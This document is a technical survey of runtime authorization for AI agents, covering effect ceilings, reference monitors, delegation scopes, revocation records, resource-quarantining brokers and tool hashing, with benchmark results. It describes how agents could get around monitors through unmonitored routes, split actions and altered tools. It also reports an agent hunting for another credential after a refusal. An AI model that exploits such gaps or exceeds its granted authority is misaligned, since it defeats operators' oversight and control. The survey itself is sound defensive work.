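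A ⊆ A⁺ and A⁺ ⊆ B together imply A ⊆ B.

However, A⁺ may include effects the agent could never cause, so the company may reject a harmless agent. Zhang and Zhang consider it an open problem to find a good A⁺ for agents that change as they work. One difficulty is that changes that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For instance, an agent might add a software package and later edit a configuration file, and only the two changes together open a connection to the internet.

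Shi and colleagues have a stronger example. An agent with permission to read email can summarize meeting notes or collect password-reset links. Both are uses of the same permission, so a bound includes both, and the company cannot tell from it which one the agent will choose. If the company cannot accept the theft of reset links, it has to block the agent's access to those messages or check what the agent does with them during the run.

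## The case for enforcing a limit at each action

A company that checks an agent's actions during the run does not have to predict what authority the agent will acquire. It can set a limit on the agent's effects in advance and block any action that would exceed it, whatever authority the agent has acquired by then.

The engineer might decide at 09:00 that the release agent may read the repository, run tests, deploy one service and create test machines, but may not email customers or read the company's cloud storage. If the agent later calls the email function in the release-notes tool, the runtime monitor blocks the call, even though nobody foresaw that function.

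### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a monitor of this kind can enforce. The monitor observes a program's steps and stops the program if the next step would break the policy. It has no information about later steps, or about other ways the run could have gone, so it has to judge each run by itself. If Π is the set of runs the program could produce, the policy must have the form

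for every run σ in Π, p(σ) is true,

where p is a test on a single run. Every violation must also show up after finitely many steps, and no later step may repair it. Schneider calls such policies safety properties, which are not the same thing as the safety question about access rights.

One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in one that allows sending, and the first file read moves it to one that blocks every send. A monitor can also enforce access control, because each violation ends in one forbidden operation. It can keep the access matrix as its state and update the matrix whenever someone grants or removes a right, so it can follow rights an agent acquires during the run.

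An attack-path tool answers questions about all the runs in Π, while a monitor observes only one. "The release agent could read the storage" means that at least one run in Π contains such a read, but a monitor can detect only whether the current run is about to contain one. A monitor that refuses every read of the storage nevertheless removes all such runs from Π, which makes the statement false even if nobody has worked out whether it was true before. The drawback is that the team gets no advance warning. If the agent never tries to read the storage, nobody learns that the path is open, and an intruder who gets around the monitor can still use it.

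A monitor can observe some events without being able to stop them. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé et al., 2012) adds this distinction to Schneider's theory. A monitor can block logins for a set time after a failure, but it cannot guarantee that a service delivers within a set time, because it cannot stop time from passing. According to the paper, most monitors can also only observe when roles and permissions are assigned, though a monitor can take the new permissions into account when deciding on later actions.

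Agents acquire much of their authority through events that the company's gateway usually cannot stop, such as a cloud provider attaching a default identity to a machine or a tool server adding a function. The gateway therefore cannot ensure that the agent never holds an identity that can read the storage, but it can prevent the agent from reading the storage, provided that every read has to pass through the gateway.

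Limits on information flow are harder to enforce at each action, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have produced if the secret had been different. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this point to agents, using the example of a scheduling assistant that may tell people when its user is free but not why the user is busy at other times. Suppose the user is busy on Tuesday and free on Wednesday and Thursday. The assistant offers Wednesday if Tuesday's appointment is a confidential job interview, and Thursday if it is an ordinary meeting. Either offer is acceptable alone, and only comparing the two cases shows that the offer depended on the secret.

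Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects none of these violations. In their tests, nine language models approved the separate actions almost every time but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together. A company could prevent the leak by refusing all disclosures once the assistant has read the reasons for the appointments, but the assistant would be of little use for scheduling.

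Tool calls that nobody can undo restrict a monitor further. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A monitor could enforce this rule by holding each payment until its confirmation arrived. A monitor that can only allow or refuse payments cannot enforce it, because it cannot recall a payment that is never confirmed, and refusing payments would also block some that would have been confirmed. Rules that depend on a running record are easier to enforce. A monitor can cap daily transfers by keeping a counter for each recipient, and it can stop all messages after a user withdraws access by recording the withdrawal. A ban on emailing personal data requires a judgment about each email's contents, so its reliability depends on whoever or whatever makes that judgment.

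Ray also shows that records of an agent running without a monitor may not predict how it will behave with one, because a refusal changes what the agent tries next. PocketOS's agent looked for another token after a credential error. A monitor that covers only the obvious route may therefore push an agent toward an unmonitored one.

### A ceiling that nothing in the run can raise

Zhang and Zhang set out a model for agents that change while they work. When a user grants authority, the grant fixes an effect ceiling B, which is a set of effects such as updating files in one repository. During the run, the system proposes some authority for the agent, and the monitor cuts the proposal down to what the ceiling allows:

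P = P_proposed ∩ B.

The result, P, is the agent's active authority. It can shrink at any time, but it can grow only within B and only on evidence that the grant specifies, such as a record of passed tests. Only a new grant from the user can replace B. If the release agent's software responds to the new tool by proposing {read repository, run tests, email customers}, the intersection leaves {read repository, run tests}.

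The grant also lists the kinds of change it allows. If any other kind of change occurs, the monitor suspends the grant before the next action, even if every effect would stay below the ceiling. The release agent's grant might allow new tokens and subagents but not a switch to another company's model, because the user never assessed the program that would then be using the grant. The list should cover changes in the stage of the task as well as in components, because an agent can move from testing code to publishing it, which has much larger consequences, without changing its model or tools.

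The security argument compares four sets. For an action a in state S, Eff(S, a) is the set of effects the action really has, and Req(a) is the set of effects the monitor attributes to the request. The monitor allows the action only if Req(a) ⊆ P. If the monitor has also understood the request correctly, then

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B.

Every effect of every allowed action therefore stays within the limit, no matter which tools or tokens the agent has picked up. This argument depends on several assumptions, and the release agent could exceed the limit if any of them failed.

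| Assumption | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Every relevant effect passes through the monitor | The agent logs in to its test machine and reads the storage from there, and the monitor receives no request |
| The monitor's account of a request includes everything the request will do | A call that looks like a local test also sends data to an outside server |
| Agents pass on no more authority than they hold | A subagent arrives with its own mail tool and emails customers |
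| The agent cannot alter the monitor | The agent adds an effect to the ceiling and then causes it |
| Each action relies on a single grant | The agent combines a grant to read customer records with a grant to send email, in one action that neither grant covers |

Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which only the monitor's information is wrong. The same thing could happen with the release agent. Its grant becomes invalid when network tools are added, but the agent's software installs one and reloads its settings without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs the tests, which the ceiling permits, and directs their output to the new tool's server. The monitor's records contain no network tool, so it applies its rules correctly, treats the request as a local test and allows it. The output leaves the company, and the agent can repeat this any number of times.

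If the monitor had detected the tool, it would have suspended the grant. If the company instead wants the grant to stay in force when new tools are added, either the monitor must detect that this test run sends data out, or something below the level of tool calls must block the connection. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes AgentBound, which confines the processes that run MCP servers, and ceLLMate, which intercepts a browser's web requests. Such systems can cover routes that a check on tool calls misses, but someone has to translate "do not email customers" into rules about processes and connections.

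The test machine raises the same difficulty. Whoever controls a machine can do everything its identity permits, even though the request to create it looks like a single effect. A correct Req(a) for creating a machine with the default identity would have to include reading the company's storage. The monitor would then refuse the request at 09:15, and the agent would have to ask for a machine with a weaker identity.

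In the fuller version of Zhang and Zhang's model, the monitor recomputes A⁺, a bound on everything the agent could do, before each action and checks that A⁺ still fits below the ceiling. If the monitor cannot rule out that some permitted call would have a forbidden effect, it refuses every action under the grant, including harmless ones. The model has not yet been tested experimentally, so nobody knows how often this would happen.

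A fixed ceiling also doesn't remove authority that the agent no longer needs. A record of passed tests stays true, so active authority tends to rise to the ceiling and stay there. Zhang and Zhang suggest dropping any authority that the agent has not used for a set number of steps. The agent can earn it back the same way, so this reduces exposure to accidents but leaves the worst case at B. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for coding agents, under which a temporary capability ends with the episode that justified it and only a new, logged grant can restore it. Under that rule, the release agent would lose its production access when the deployment finished, even if the role had not yet expired.

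### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden one

A ceiling limits each effect separately. If it allows both reading customer records and sending email, the agent can email the records to a stranger. Each action may pass a monitor that ignores history. In tests by Pandey and colleagues, a live agent exceeded its user's overall consent in 22 of 60 runs, although each step passed its own check. A guard that accounted for how the actions combined eliminated these failures.

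Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, presents a monitor that keeps such a history across a whole chain of agents. Each agent has a scope with four parts: the resources R it may use, the types of action A it may take, the classes of data D it may handle, and the combinations of actions X that it must not complete. When one agent delegates to another, the system combines the parent's scope with the scope of the child's role:

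S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

Permissions can only shrink along the chain, and prohibitions can only accumulate.

The monitor also enforces six budgets, covering delegation depth, total potential damage, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across domains, and compute. A subagent starts with its parent's usage already counted against its budgets. Suppose the company gives every resource a damage score between 0 and 1, and the release agent has used 0.6 of a damage budget of 1. A tester it starts can then use only resources that score 0.4 or less. Muruaga proves that no agent in a chain can reach more than its parent could. The proof compares each agent only with its parent, so it does not limit what siblings can use together. Three testers with 0.4 each could use 1.2 in total unless the monitor counted their usage against one shared budget.

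To enforce X, a list of forbidden combinations of actions, the monitor records the types of action that have occurred in the session and refuses any action that would complete a combination. If X contains the pair "read confidential data" and "send outside the company", the agent may do either one but not both. An agent could avoid that pair by copying the data into a file and sending the file to a colleague, so X can also contain longer sequences. The monitor prevents every forbidden outcome if each one requires a combination in X. The list must be complete and stay fixed during the session. The monitor must also decide on one action at a time, or two subagents could each perform half of a forbidden pair at the same moment.

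Muruaga evaluated the system on 3,154 cases, most of them from public benchmarks. For 609 cases from AgentDojo, which has agents do office, banking, travel and chat tasks, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call. This simulates a model that the attacker controls, so the result depends mainly on the monitor.

| Benchmark and type of attack | Success without the monitor | Success with it |
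|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, sending out data or money | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent, data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench, disruptive | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench, stealthy | 100% | 30.0% |

Data theft takes at least two steps, reading and sending, so the monitor can stop it by forbidding that pair. Much of the direct harm requires only one permitted action with a bad detail, as when an agent that may make payments pays the wrong account. The monitor has no rule against that. Of the 18 AgentDojo attacks that still succeeded, 14 used a type of action that the legitimate task also needed, usually creating a calendar event. The other four succeeded because the forbidden pairs did not include reading followed by deletion.

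The zeros depend heavily on the lists. On InjecAgent, the test amounts to looking up whether the attack completes a combination in X, and when Muruaga removed a single pair, 39.9% of the data thefts succeeded. The result shows that someone can write an adequate list for known attacks, but not that a company's own list will be adequate. Progent, which checks each tool call against written rules, also stopped every attack in a comparison on AgentDojo and completed about as many legitimate tasks. AgentDojo therefore gives little evidence that checking session history protects better than careful rules for individual calls.

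With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the monitor reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed by 13.9 percentage points when it refused everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve. The checks added little delay, with 99% taking 0.24 milliseconds or less on an idle laptop, not counting model or network time.

An attacker can still read data in one session and send it in the next, because the history resets each session. Surapani and colleagues name aggregation bounds and runtime enforcement as the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization. The benchmark attacks also did not adapt to refusals, although Ray's result suggests that a real agent or attacker would.

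### What a monitor must remember when someone revokes a grant

A monitor that tracks delegation also needs to record how each agent got its authority. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) explains why with two situations that look identical until someone revokes a grant. Suppose Company A lets a coordinating agent export data, and the coordinator passes that right to a release agent. Company B does the same but also grants the right to the release agent directly. In both companies, the same agents may export data, and the same agents can reach one another through grants.

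Both companies now revoke the coordinator's right. The release agent loses its right at Company A but keeps it at Company B. A monitor that stored only the list of agents that may export data would treat the two cases alike and get one wrong. VERA's rule that access survives as long as an independent path supports it needs the individual grants for the same reason. An attack-path snapshot contains this information if it keeps its edges, but a report that lists only who can reach what does not.

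Choi and colleagues calculate how many bits a monitor has to store for N agents and r rights. If nobody can revoke anything, it needs only one bit for each pair of agent and right, or rN bits in total. With revocation, it may need one bit for every possible direct grant. Each agent can receive a right from the company or from any of the other N − 1 agents, which makes N possible grantors and a total of rN² bits.

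The requirement rises from 13 bits to 169 for the release agent's family of 13 agents and a single right. It rises from 100,000 bits to 100 million, or about 12.5 megabytes, for 1,000 agents and 100 rights. A database can hold that easily. A company could save space by letting each agent receive a right from only one grantor, but then it couldn't set up the backup grant that Company B relies on.

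The monitor's designers also have to decide what happens to grants that depended on a revoked one. If the monitor keeps them dormant, they take effect again when someone restores the coordinator's right. If it deletes them, somebody has to reissue them. A team that suspends an agent during an incident should know which rule applies before restoring the agent, because dormant grants could automatically restore access for subagents that nobody has checked.

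Language models did poorly at keeping this record themselves. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues had two open-weight models, Qwen and Gemma, update a short memory as grants and revocations arrived, then decide whether an action was still authorized. The cases came in pairs with opposite answers, and a model got credit for a pair only if it answered both correctly. Qwen solved 57 of 96 pairs from its own memory and 94 from an exact record. Gemma solved 61 from its own memory and 88 from an exact record.

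In a separate experiment, Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions in 128 runs with an authorization check that was only advisory, and all eight took effect. It also attempted eight in 128 runs with a gate that could refuse actions, and none took effect. Eight attempts is a small number. The gate blocked the unauthorized actions without improving the model's decisions, and it could block them only because it had its own trusted record of the grants.

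### Who sets the ceiling, and from what

A ceiling is itself a static permission set, which is one objection to it. Like a snapshot recorded at 09:00, a ceiling written at 09:00 stays the same while the agent changes. But a ceiling lists effects, whereas a snapshot lists the roles, tokens and tools through which an agent can act. A new token can make the snapshot incomplete, but the ceiling applies to any tool or token that could produce those effects. If PocketOS had limited its agent to changes in staging, that limit would have covered the stray token before anyone knew it existed. The limit would have worked only if the agent's calls to Railway had passed through a monitor that could recognize the deletion of a production volume.

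A gap in a snapshot can falsely reassure the team, but if a ceiling omits a database that the agent needs, the monitor refuses access and the team finds out when the task fails. Lists of forbidden combinations lack this advantage, because the monitor allows any pair left off the list.

Someone still has to choose the ceiling, and Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for doing so. They leave the choice to product defaults, company policy or the rules of the task. A ceiling that is too high gives little protection, while one that is too low keeps interrupting useful work. A language model could draft the ceiling, but the draft would need careful review. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and also granted unused or sensitive ones.

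Whoever approves the ceiling should assume that a hostile agent will use all of it, since the security argument rules out nothing below B. The other approaches can help with choosing the ceiling. The fullest version of the 09:00 graph showed a path from the release agent to the cloud storage. An engineer who saw that path could leave the storage out of the ceiling and replace the default identity that led to it. She could do this without predicting whether the agent would create a machine, as long as she knew that preparing a release doesn't require the company's stored files.

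The policy being enforced can itself contain mistakes, especially when it has many rules. *Tether* (2026) describes a monitor whose benchmark policy has 24 rules, seven of them solely for protecting secrets, plus lists of exceptions. To catch mistakes, users can check a policy before relying on it. The user states something that must never happen, and a language model tries either to prove in Lean, a proof-checking language, that the policy prevents it, or to find a sequence of permitted actions that causes it. A successful proof covers sequences of any length. Schneider's limit does not apply, because the proof covers all the runs the policy would allow, before any of them happens.

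Such a proof concerns the written rules, and the monitor must still identify real actions correctly. Zabolotnii tested a strict rule that blocks a coding agent's action if any mandatory check fails. A model from another vendor wrote 124 new cases without access to the checks, and 79 of them contained a planted fault. The strict rule let 35 of the 79 through because none of its checks covered those faults. A rule that added up weighted risk scores let through the same number, even after tuning in hindsight. The release agent's ceiling has the same weakness. It can exclude emailing customers, but the monitor will enforce that only if it can detect that a function in a newly installed tool sends them email.

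## Checking an acquired resource before it can be used

A monitor with no record of the provider's default identity would have allowed the release agent's 09:15 request for a test machine. After the provider creates the machine, but before the agent can use it, the company has one more chance to discover that the machine can read the company's cloud storage.

In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose a system that checks a resource after an agent acquires it and before the agent can use it. They point out that checks on payments, budgets and service calls can establish whether an agent may acquire something, but not whether it may use what it receives.

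### Three valid transactions

Zhu and Wang describe three cases, which they call witnesses, in which every transaction is valid and the result still breaks the company's policy.

In one example, a task is allowed to spend $20 on a single isolated, read-only machine. The price is within the limit, the order matches the user's instructions, and the provider issues a correct receipt. But the machine comes with an administrator credential and can affect outside networks.

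In another case, the policy allows only one active worker agent, but the agent enrolls four free workers under four aliases. No spending limit can prevent this, because the workers cost nothing.

In the last case, the policy allows one active credential. The agent buys a service, receives a credential, gets a refund and buys again. The budget shows one purchase, but the provider never canceled the first credential, so the agent now has two working credentials.

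Zhu and Wang prove that no check of the transaction alone can handle the paid machine correctly. Let z be the transaction record, which consists of the caller, the service, the price, the token's scope, the user's instructions, the item ordered and the receipt. Suppose z would be the same whether the provider returned a read-only machine or one with administrator rights. The check is a function f(z), so it gives the same answer for both machines. Accepting both lets the administrator credential through, while refusing both blocks the read-only machine, which the policy permits.

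Four enrollment records look the same whether they belong to four customers or to one agent with four aliases, and a refund record looks the same whether or not the old credential still works. The company therefore has to inspect the resource it received, unless the provider guarantees an upper limit on what that resource could be.

### Permission to attach an identity

Cloud providers already have a partial safeguard. On AWS, a user launching a machine with a particular role needs one permission to launch it and another, PassRole, to give it that role. AWS gives the example of Alice, who is not allowed to use its storage service. If she could pass a role with storage access to another service, that service could use the storage on her behalf. An administrator can prevent this by listing the roles she may pass.

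If the release agent could pass only roles without storage access, AWS would refuse a request to launch a machine with a role that had it. This is better than inspecting the machine afterwards, because AWS never creates it. AWS's *Grant permissions to attach an IAM role to an instance* also lists permissions for attaching, replacing and detaching a role, so a company can control changes to an existing machine's role.

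PassRole restricts which roles a user may pass, but does not compare those roles' permissions with the user's own. AWS advises administrators to make that comparison themselves. Administrators can also approve roles by name prefix, which covers any role later created with that prefix. For most services, AWS checks PassRole once, during setup, not each time the service assumes the role. If an administrator later gives the role access to storage, machines that already have the role gain that access without another PassRole check.

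A user can also avoid the check by leaving the role out of a request. When a user creates an Auto Scaling group, which adds and removes machines as demand changes, AWS requires the PassRole permission if the user names the service's standard role. If the user names no role, AWS uses the same one without requiring the permission. The service uses this role for its own operations on the group, so the user, unlike the release agent, does not gain an identity. Still, a reviewer cannot assume that every role in use has passed a PassRole check.

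Google Cloud has a similar permission, called actAs. Some of its services, including App Engine, used to let users attach identities without it. Google acknowledges that this might have given users "elevated, non-obvious permissions".

These rules also complicate an event feed, because PassRole is a permission, not a call, and AWS's CloudTrail log has no entry for its use. A team has to find the role in the record of the call that created or changed the resource. Zhu and Wang would keep the providers' rules and use the resulting decisions as evidence, since the rules do not count free workers across aliases or determine whether a refunded credential still works.

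### Six stages from request to use

Zhu and Wang place a broker between the agent and the provider. The broker is a trusted program that requests resources and keeps the results out of the agent's reach until they pass a further check. For the test machine, the process would run as follows:

1. The agent proposes the machine. The broker checks that the grant is current and allows this provider, purpose and type of resource.
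2. The broker reserves the money or quota that the machine will use.
3. The broker dispatches the request with a fixed key. If the connection fails, it retries with the same key, so that a retry does not count as a new acquisition.
4. The broker puts the result in quarantine. It can create the machine switched off, cut off its network access, or keep the agent behind a gateway.
5. A program called a resolver asks the provider how the machine is actually configured, including its identity and network access. If it cannot establish a relevant detail, it assumes a proven upper limit. If it has no such limit, the machine stays in quarantine.
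6. The broker decides whether to activate the machine. If so, it gives the agent a handle that works only through the broker, and never the underlying credential.

At the fifth stage, the resolver finds the default identity and its access to storage. The release agent's ceiling excludes that access, so the broker leaves the machine in quarantine. Nobody had to know the default before the request, but the resolver must be able to look up an identity's permissions.

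The provider has still created a machine, which may cost money until somebody deletes it. Quarantine also cannot undo anything that happens during creation. A startup script that runs as soon as the machine exists may act before the resolver finishes, unless the broker can create the machine switched off.

The configuration could change between the resolver's report and activation, so the broker queries the provider again before it commits. It also checks each later use of the handle and issues a permit for one specific action. The system must use up the permit at the same moment the action takes effect. If someone revokes the grant or changes the policy after the permit is issued but before it is used, the action fails. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) describes a similar safeguard for ordinary tool calls, in which the runtime rechecks current grants after a user approves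 a call.

The broker records payment, delivery and authority separately. A machine can be inactive even after it has been paid for and delivered, and a credential can remain active after a refund. If the provider does not respond in time, the broker treats the outcome as unknown. A machine that arrives an hour later goes into quarantine like any other newly delivered machine.

### Counting everything the agent holds

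At the activation stage, the broker considers the new resource together with everything already active. Zhu and Wang illustrate why with a policy that lets an agent read sensitive data or publish outside the company, but not both. For example, the release agent might start with neither kind of credential, then request one to read customer records and another to publish release notes on a public site.

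| Credentials held | Is each one allowed separately? | Is the whole set allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes |
| Read customer records | yes | yes |
| Publish outside the company | yes | yes |
| Both | yes | no |

No list of allowed items can express this policy. If the list contains both credentials, it permits the pair, and if it omits either one, it forbids something the policy allows. The policy has to be a test Φ on the whole set H of active resources, and the broker activates a new resource x only if

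Φ(H ∪ {x}) is true.

If the agent activates the reading credential first, H already contains it when the publishing credential arrives. The pair fails the test, so the publishing credential stays in quarantine. In the opposite order, the reading credential stays in quarantine.

Zhu and Wang require that removing or weakening a resource never turns a permitted set into a forbidden one. If H₁ is a reduced version of H₂, then

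Φ(H₂) implies Φ(H₁).

This condition prevents an agent from getting around the policy by splitting an acquisition into small orders. If the complete set of resources would break the policy, the broker's test fails when the last piece arrives, because it checks all the pieces together. Any earlier pieces that remain active form a set that the policy permits. The condition also means that a rule such as "always keep a backup credential" cannot be part of Φ, because deleting the backup would break it. The company has to check such rules separately.

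For the four free workers, the broker must first establish that all four aliases belong to the same controller. It can then activate one worker and leave three in quarantine. A new grant does not reset the count, because the broker combines all grants that have the same issuer, controller and policy version. The count therefore also includes sibling agents, which Muruaga's proof does not cover.

After the refund, the first credential still counts as active. The second stays in quarantine until the provider confirms that it has destroyed the first credential, or the broker permanently blocks that credential's use. The agent's own report that it deleted the first credential is not enough.

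The read-or-publish rule covers only what the agent holds at one time. An agent could read customer records, keep a copy, give up the reading credential and then activate the publishing one. To prevent that, the company would also need a record of past actions, such as the session history in Muruaga's monitor.

### The tests

Zhu and Wang tested the design on 60 simulated traces, each a short sequence of events with a known correct outcome. They wrote four benign and eight unsafe traces for each of five kinds of resource: paid services, API quotas, computing environments, credentials and child agents. The unsafe traces included resources stronger than the one ordered, aliases, forbidden pairs, restored credit and policies that changed just before an action.

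The system accepted all 20 benign traces and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, 25 at activation, 5 at delivery and 10 at use. A separately written checker gave the same results for all 60 traces. The researchers also altered recorded traces in 89 ways, and the checker rejected every altered version.

These results show that the program follows its rules in the cases its designers wrote down. They do not give a failure rate, because the cases are not a sample of what agents do. The researchers also ran six simpler checks, such as one based only on price. All six accepted every trace, but the researchers had built the traces to produce that result. The comparison therefore illustrates the argument about transaction records and is not evidence about the payment or authorization systems that companies use.

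Another experiment used real containers, which are isolated environments for running programs. Components from two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, each sent tool calls for nine cases, one benign and eight unsafe, to a local test server. The researchers then passed one call from each of the 18 cases to the broker, which controlled Docker, the container software.

| Type of case | Cases | Containers created | Authorized starts | Unauthorized start requests |
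|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid from beginning to end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Unregistered tool, missing context or altered request | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing permit, or a change before the start | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Attempt to reuse a start certificate | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 18 | 12 | 4 | 0 |

The broker handled every case correctly, and the eight containers in the third row show that it could keep a real resource inactive. However, none of the eight kinds of fault involved a container that arrived with more authority than the order described. That problem motivated the design but appears only in the simulated traces. In the closest container case, the settings changed after the broker had approved them.

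The experiment used no cloud provider and no live agent, so no language model chose these calls or could look for another route after a refusal. The broker also controlled the only route to Docker. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the check can work once a request reaches the broker, but it does not show how often a live agent's requests would reach it.

Zhu and Wang also examined whether existing systems supply the information that activation needs. They listed 39 fields, such as who controls a resource and whether its holder can pass it on, and looked for each one in 32 pieces of public documentation. The documentation came from MCP, two commerce protocols, a protocol for communication between agents, and a benchmark of agents' ability to replicate themselves. This gave 1,248 pairs of a field and a piece of documentation.

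| Availability of the field | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Authenticated by the source itself | 11 |
| Available from a separate authenticated record | 6 |
| Open to independent observation | 1 |
| Unavailable from that source | 1,230 |

None of the 32 outside documents supplied all 39 fields, and combining those for the same kind of resource did not help. But the test was nearly impossible to pass, because in the researchers' own mapping for one payment protocol, the company's system has to derive 18 of the 39 fields itself. The more useful finding is that a company building the resolver needs a way to query each provider about the actual resource, because protocol records alone are not enough.

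### Resources and routes outside the design

Zhu and Wang prove that no registered resource becomes usable unless the whole active set satisfies the current policy, however many resources the agent acquires. This guarantee is broader than the tests, but the proof depends on 11 assumptions, several of which would be hard to meet in an ordinary company.

The company must register each type of resource in advance, with a resolver and a finite set of rules. This restriction avoids the general safety question, which is undecidable, but a new type of resource cannot be used until somebody writes its rules. The resolver must also be accurate. If a provider gives a machine a power that its records do not show, the broker will activate the machine based on false information.

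Every acquisition and every later use must pass through the broker. The tested versions exclude general command-line access and direct network connections, which many coding agents rely on. If a provider sends a credential straight to the agent, the broker cannot quarantine it. PocketOS's agent found its token in a file, so a broker that handled only acquisitions would never have received it. The broker could have helped only if the hosting provider had also required the broker's permit for the deletion.

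That requirement is demanding, because the provider must accept the permit and carry out the action in a single step. A program that checks a permit and then makes an ordinary call does not meet it. The container experiment did not fully meet it either, because the broker recorded the permit as used just before it sent Docker the command to start the container. A crash between the two steps could have left a record of a start that never happened.

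The design also does not cover installing an ordinary tool, unless the installation creates something such as an account, credential or cloud resource. It would therefore cover the release agent's test machine but not necessarily its release-notes tool.

### Extending the check to tools

A company could put the release-notes tool through similar stages. The broker would fetch the tool and its list of functions without letting the agent call them. A resolver would work out what each function could do, and the broker would compare the result with the agent's grant and the agent's other resources. The broker could then activate the function that writes release notes and keep the customer-email function in quarantine.

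The resolving stage is much harder for a tool than for a machine, because a cloud provider keeps an official record of a machine's identity, while a tool's own description is not reliable evidence of its effects. The company can limit what a local tool can do by restricting the files and network addresses its process can reach. If the process can connect only to the code repository, it cannot contact a mail server directly, whatever its code contains.

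The tool may also change after activation, so the grant has to apply to a particular version. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, does this with a hash, a short string computed from data that in practice changes whenever the data changes. For each tool i, the certificate covers its identifier sᵢ, version vᵢ, code or description hash hᵢ and permissions Pᵢ. The hash of the whole set is

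H = SHA-256({(s₁, v₁, h₁, P₁), …, (sₙ, vₙ, hₙ, Pₙ)}),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The system computes H again at runtime and allows access only if the result matches the certificate. If an agent approved for writing and testing code adds a web browser, H changes and the agent loses access until a person or organization approves the new set.

Under this strict rule, an agent with 20 tools that each change once a month, at different times, will need about 20 new approvals a month. A separate hash for each tool would limit the interruption to the tool that changed, but the broker would still have to check the new version against everything else the agent holds.

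Current agent software often ties approval to something looser than a tool's exact definition. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports that MCP users consent to a tool's name, and a server can keep the name while changing the definition. The paper recommends that clients store a hash of the approved definition and ask for approval again if it changes. The approval should also identify the server that supplied the tool. Otherwise a server could offer a tool with the same name as the agent's built-in file reader and receive sensitive requests meant for the built-in one.

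A definition can also stay the same while the code behind it changes. Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, found that permissions could survive such a change in all seven agent frameworks they examined. They recommend tying approval to the exact code reviewed, including its dependencies, and restricting what the code can do when it runs.

Both measures are necessary because a hash only identifies the code. ETDI, a system covered in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, has providers sign each version of a tool's definition and declare the permissions it needs. But Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* that a signature proves who published a piece of software, not what it does. A publisher can also sign malicious code.

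Binding is weakest for closed-source tools, because Zhou hashes only their public description (the name, version and request format). The hash changes if the release-notes server adds an email function to its list, but it can stay the same if the server's operator makes the existing function send a copy of every note to a competitor. The company cannot inspect or confine a server that someone else runs, so its remaining protection is to limit the data and credentials the agent sends there.

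Checking tool definitions also does not replace checking acquired resources. Zhu and Wang note that a call to a tool can create a new credential or machine without changing the tool. At 09:15, the tool that the release agent used to create its test machine had not changed, so its hash would have matched. Only inspecting the machine would have revealed its access to storage.

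## Evidence on coverage, precision and the cost of refusal

Zhu and Wang's broker protects a company only if every acquisition goes through it. The other proposals also rely on assumptions about real deployments. A monitor works only on the routes it covers, a ceiling helps only if someone can tell roughly what a task requires, and an approval step limits an agent only if the approver sometimes refuses. Researchers tested parts of these assumptions in 2025 and 2026, mostly on synthetic tasks or a single vendor's product.

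### Coverage

An event feed must record each gain in authority, and a monitor must be able to refuse each action. If agents often gain authority without a record or use it without a check, a company is better off with a fuller snapshot or a bound on the authority agents could gain later. Both start from the provider's own permissions, which apply whatever route the agent takes.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, audited three agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and MCP's authorization rules. They assumed an attacker controls everything the model writes, then asked whether the default settings would still keep the agent within its delegated authority. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product for governing agents, so they had a commercial interest in finding gaps.

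| Threat | What happens | Do the three frameworks prevent it? | Does MCP prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | Planted text leads an agent to misuse authority it rightly holds | no | no |
| Token theft | An attacker copies a token and uses it elsewhere | no | partly |
| Privilege escalation | Planted text leads an agent to gain or use permissions its task doesn't require | no | no |
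| Compromised subagent | A subagent under an attacker's control holds more authority than its task requires | no | no |

The strength of the evidence varies across systems. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model and watched forbidden tool calls execute. They only read the code that executes tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, and they judged MCP from its specification.

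The audit also derived eight requirements, including delegation that can only narrow authority, prompt revocation, and access decisions made outside the model. The three frameworks met none of them by default. MCP fully met one, short-lived tokens, and partly met several others. The partial scores are uncertain because two of the audit's tables conflict on MCP's key rotation, revocation and audit records.

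None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system, and a developer can add a gate. The audit shows that a company gets no coverage unless somebody builds it, but it doesn't measure how many companies have done so. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about an overlapping set of frameworks, which by default treat giving an agent a tool as permission to use it.

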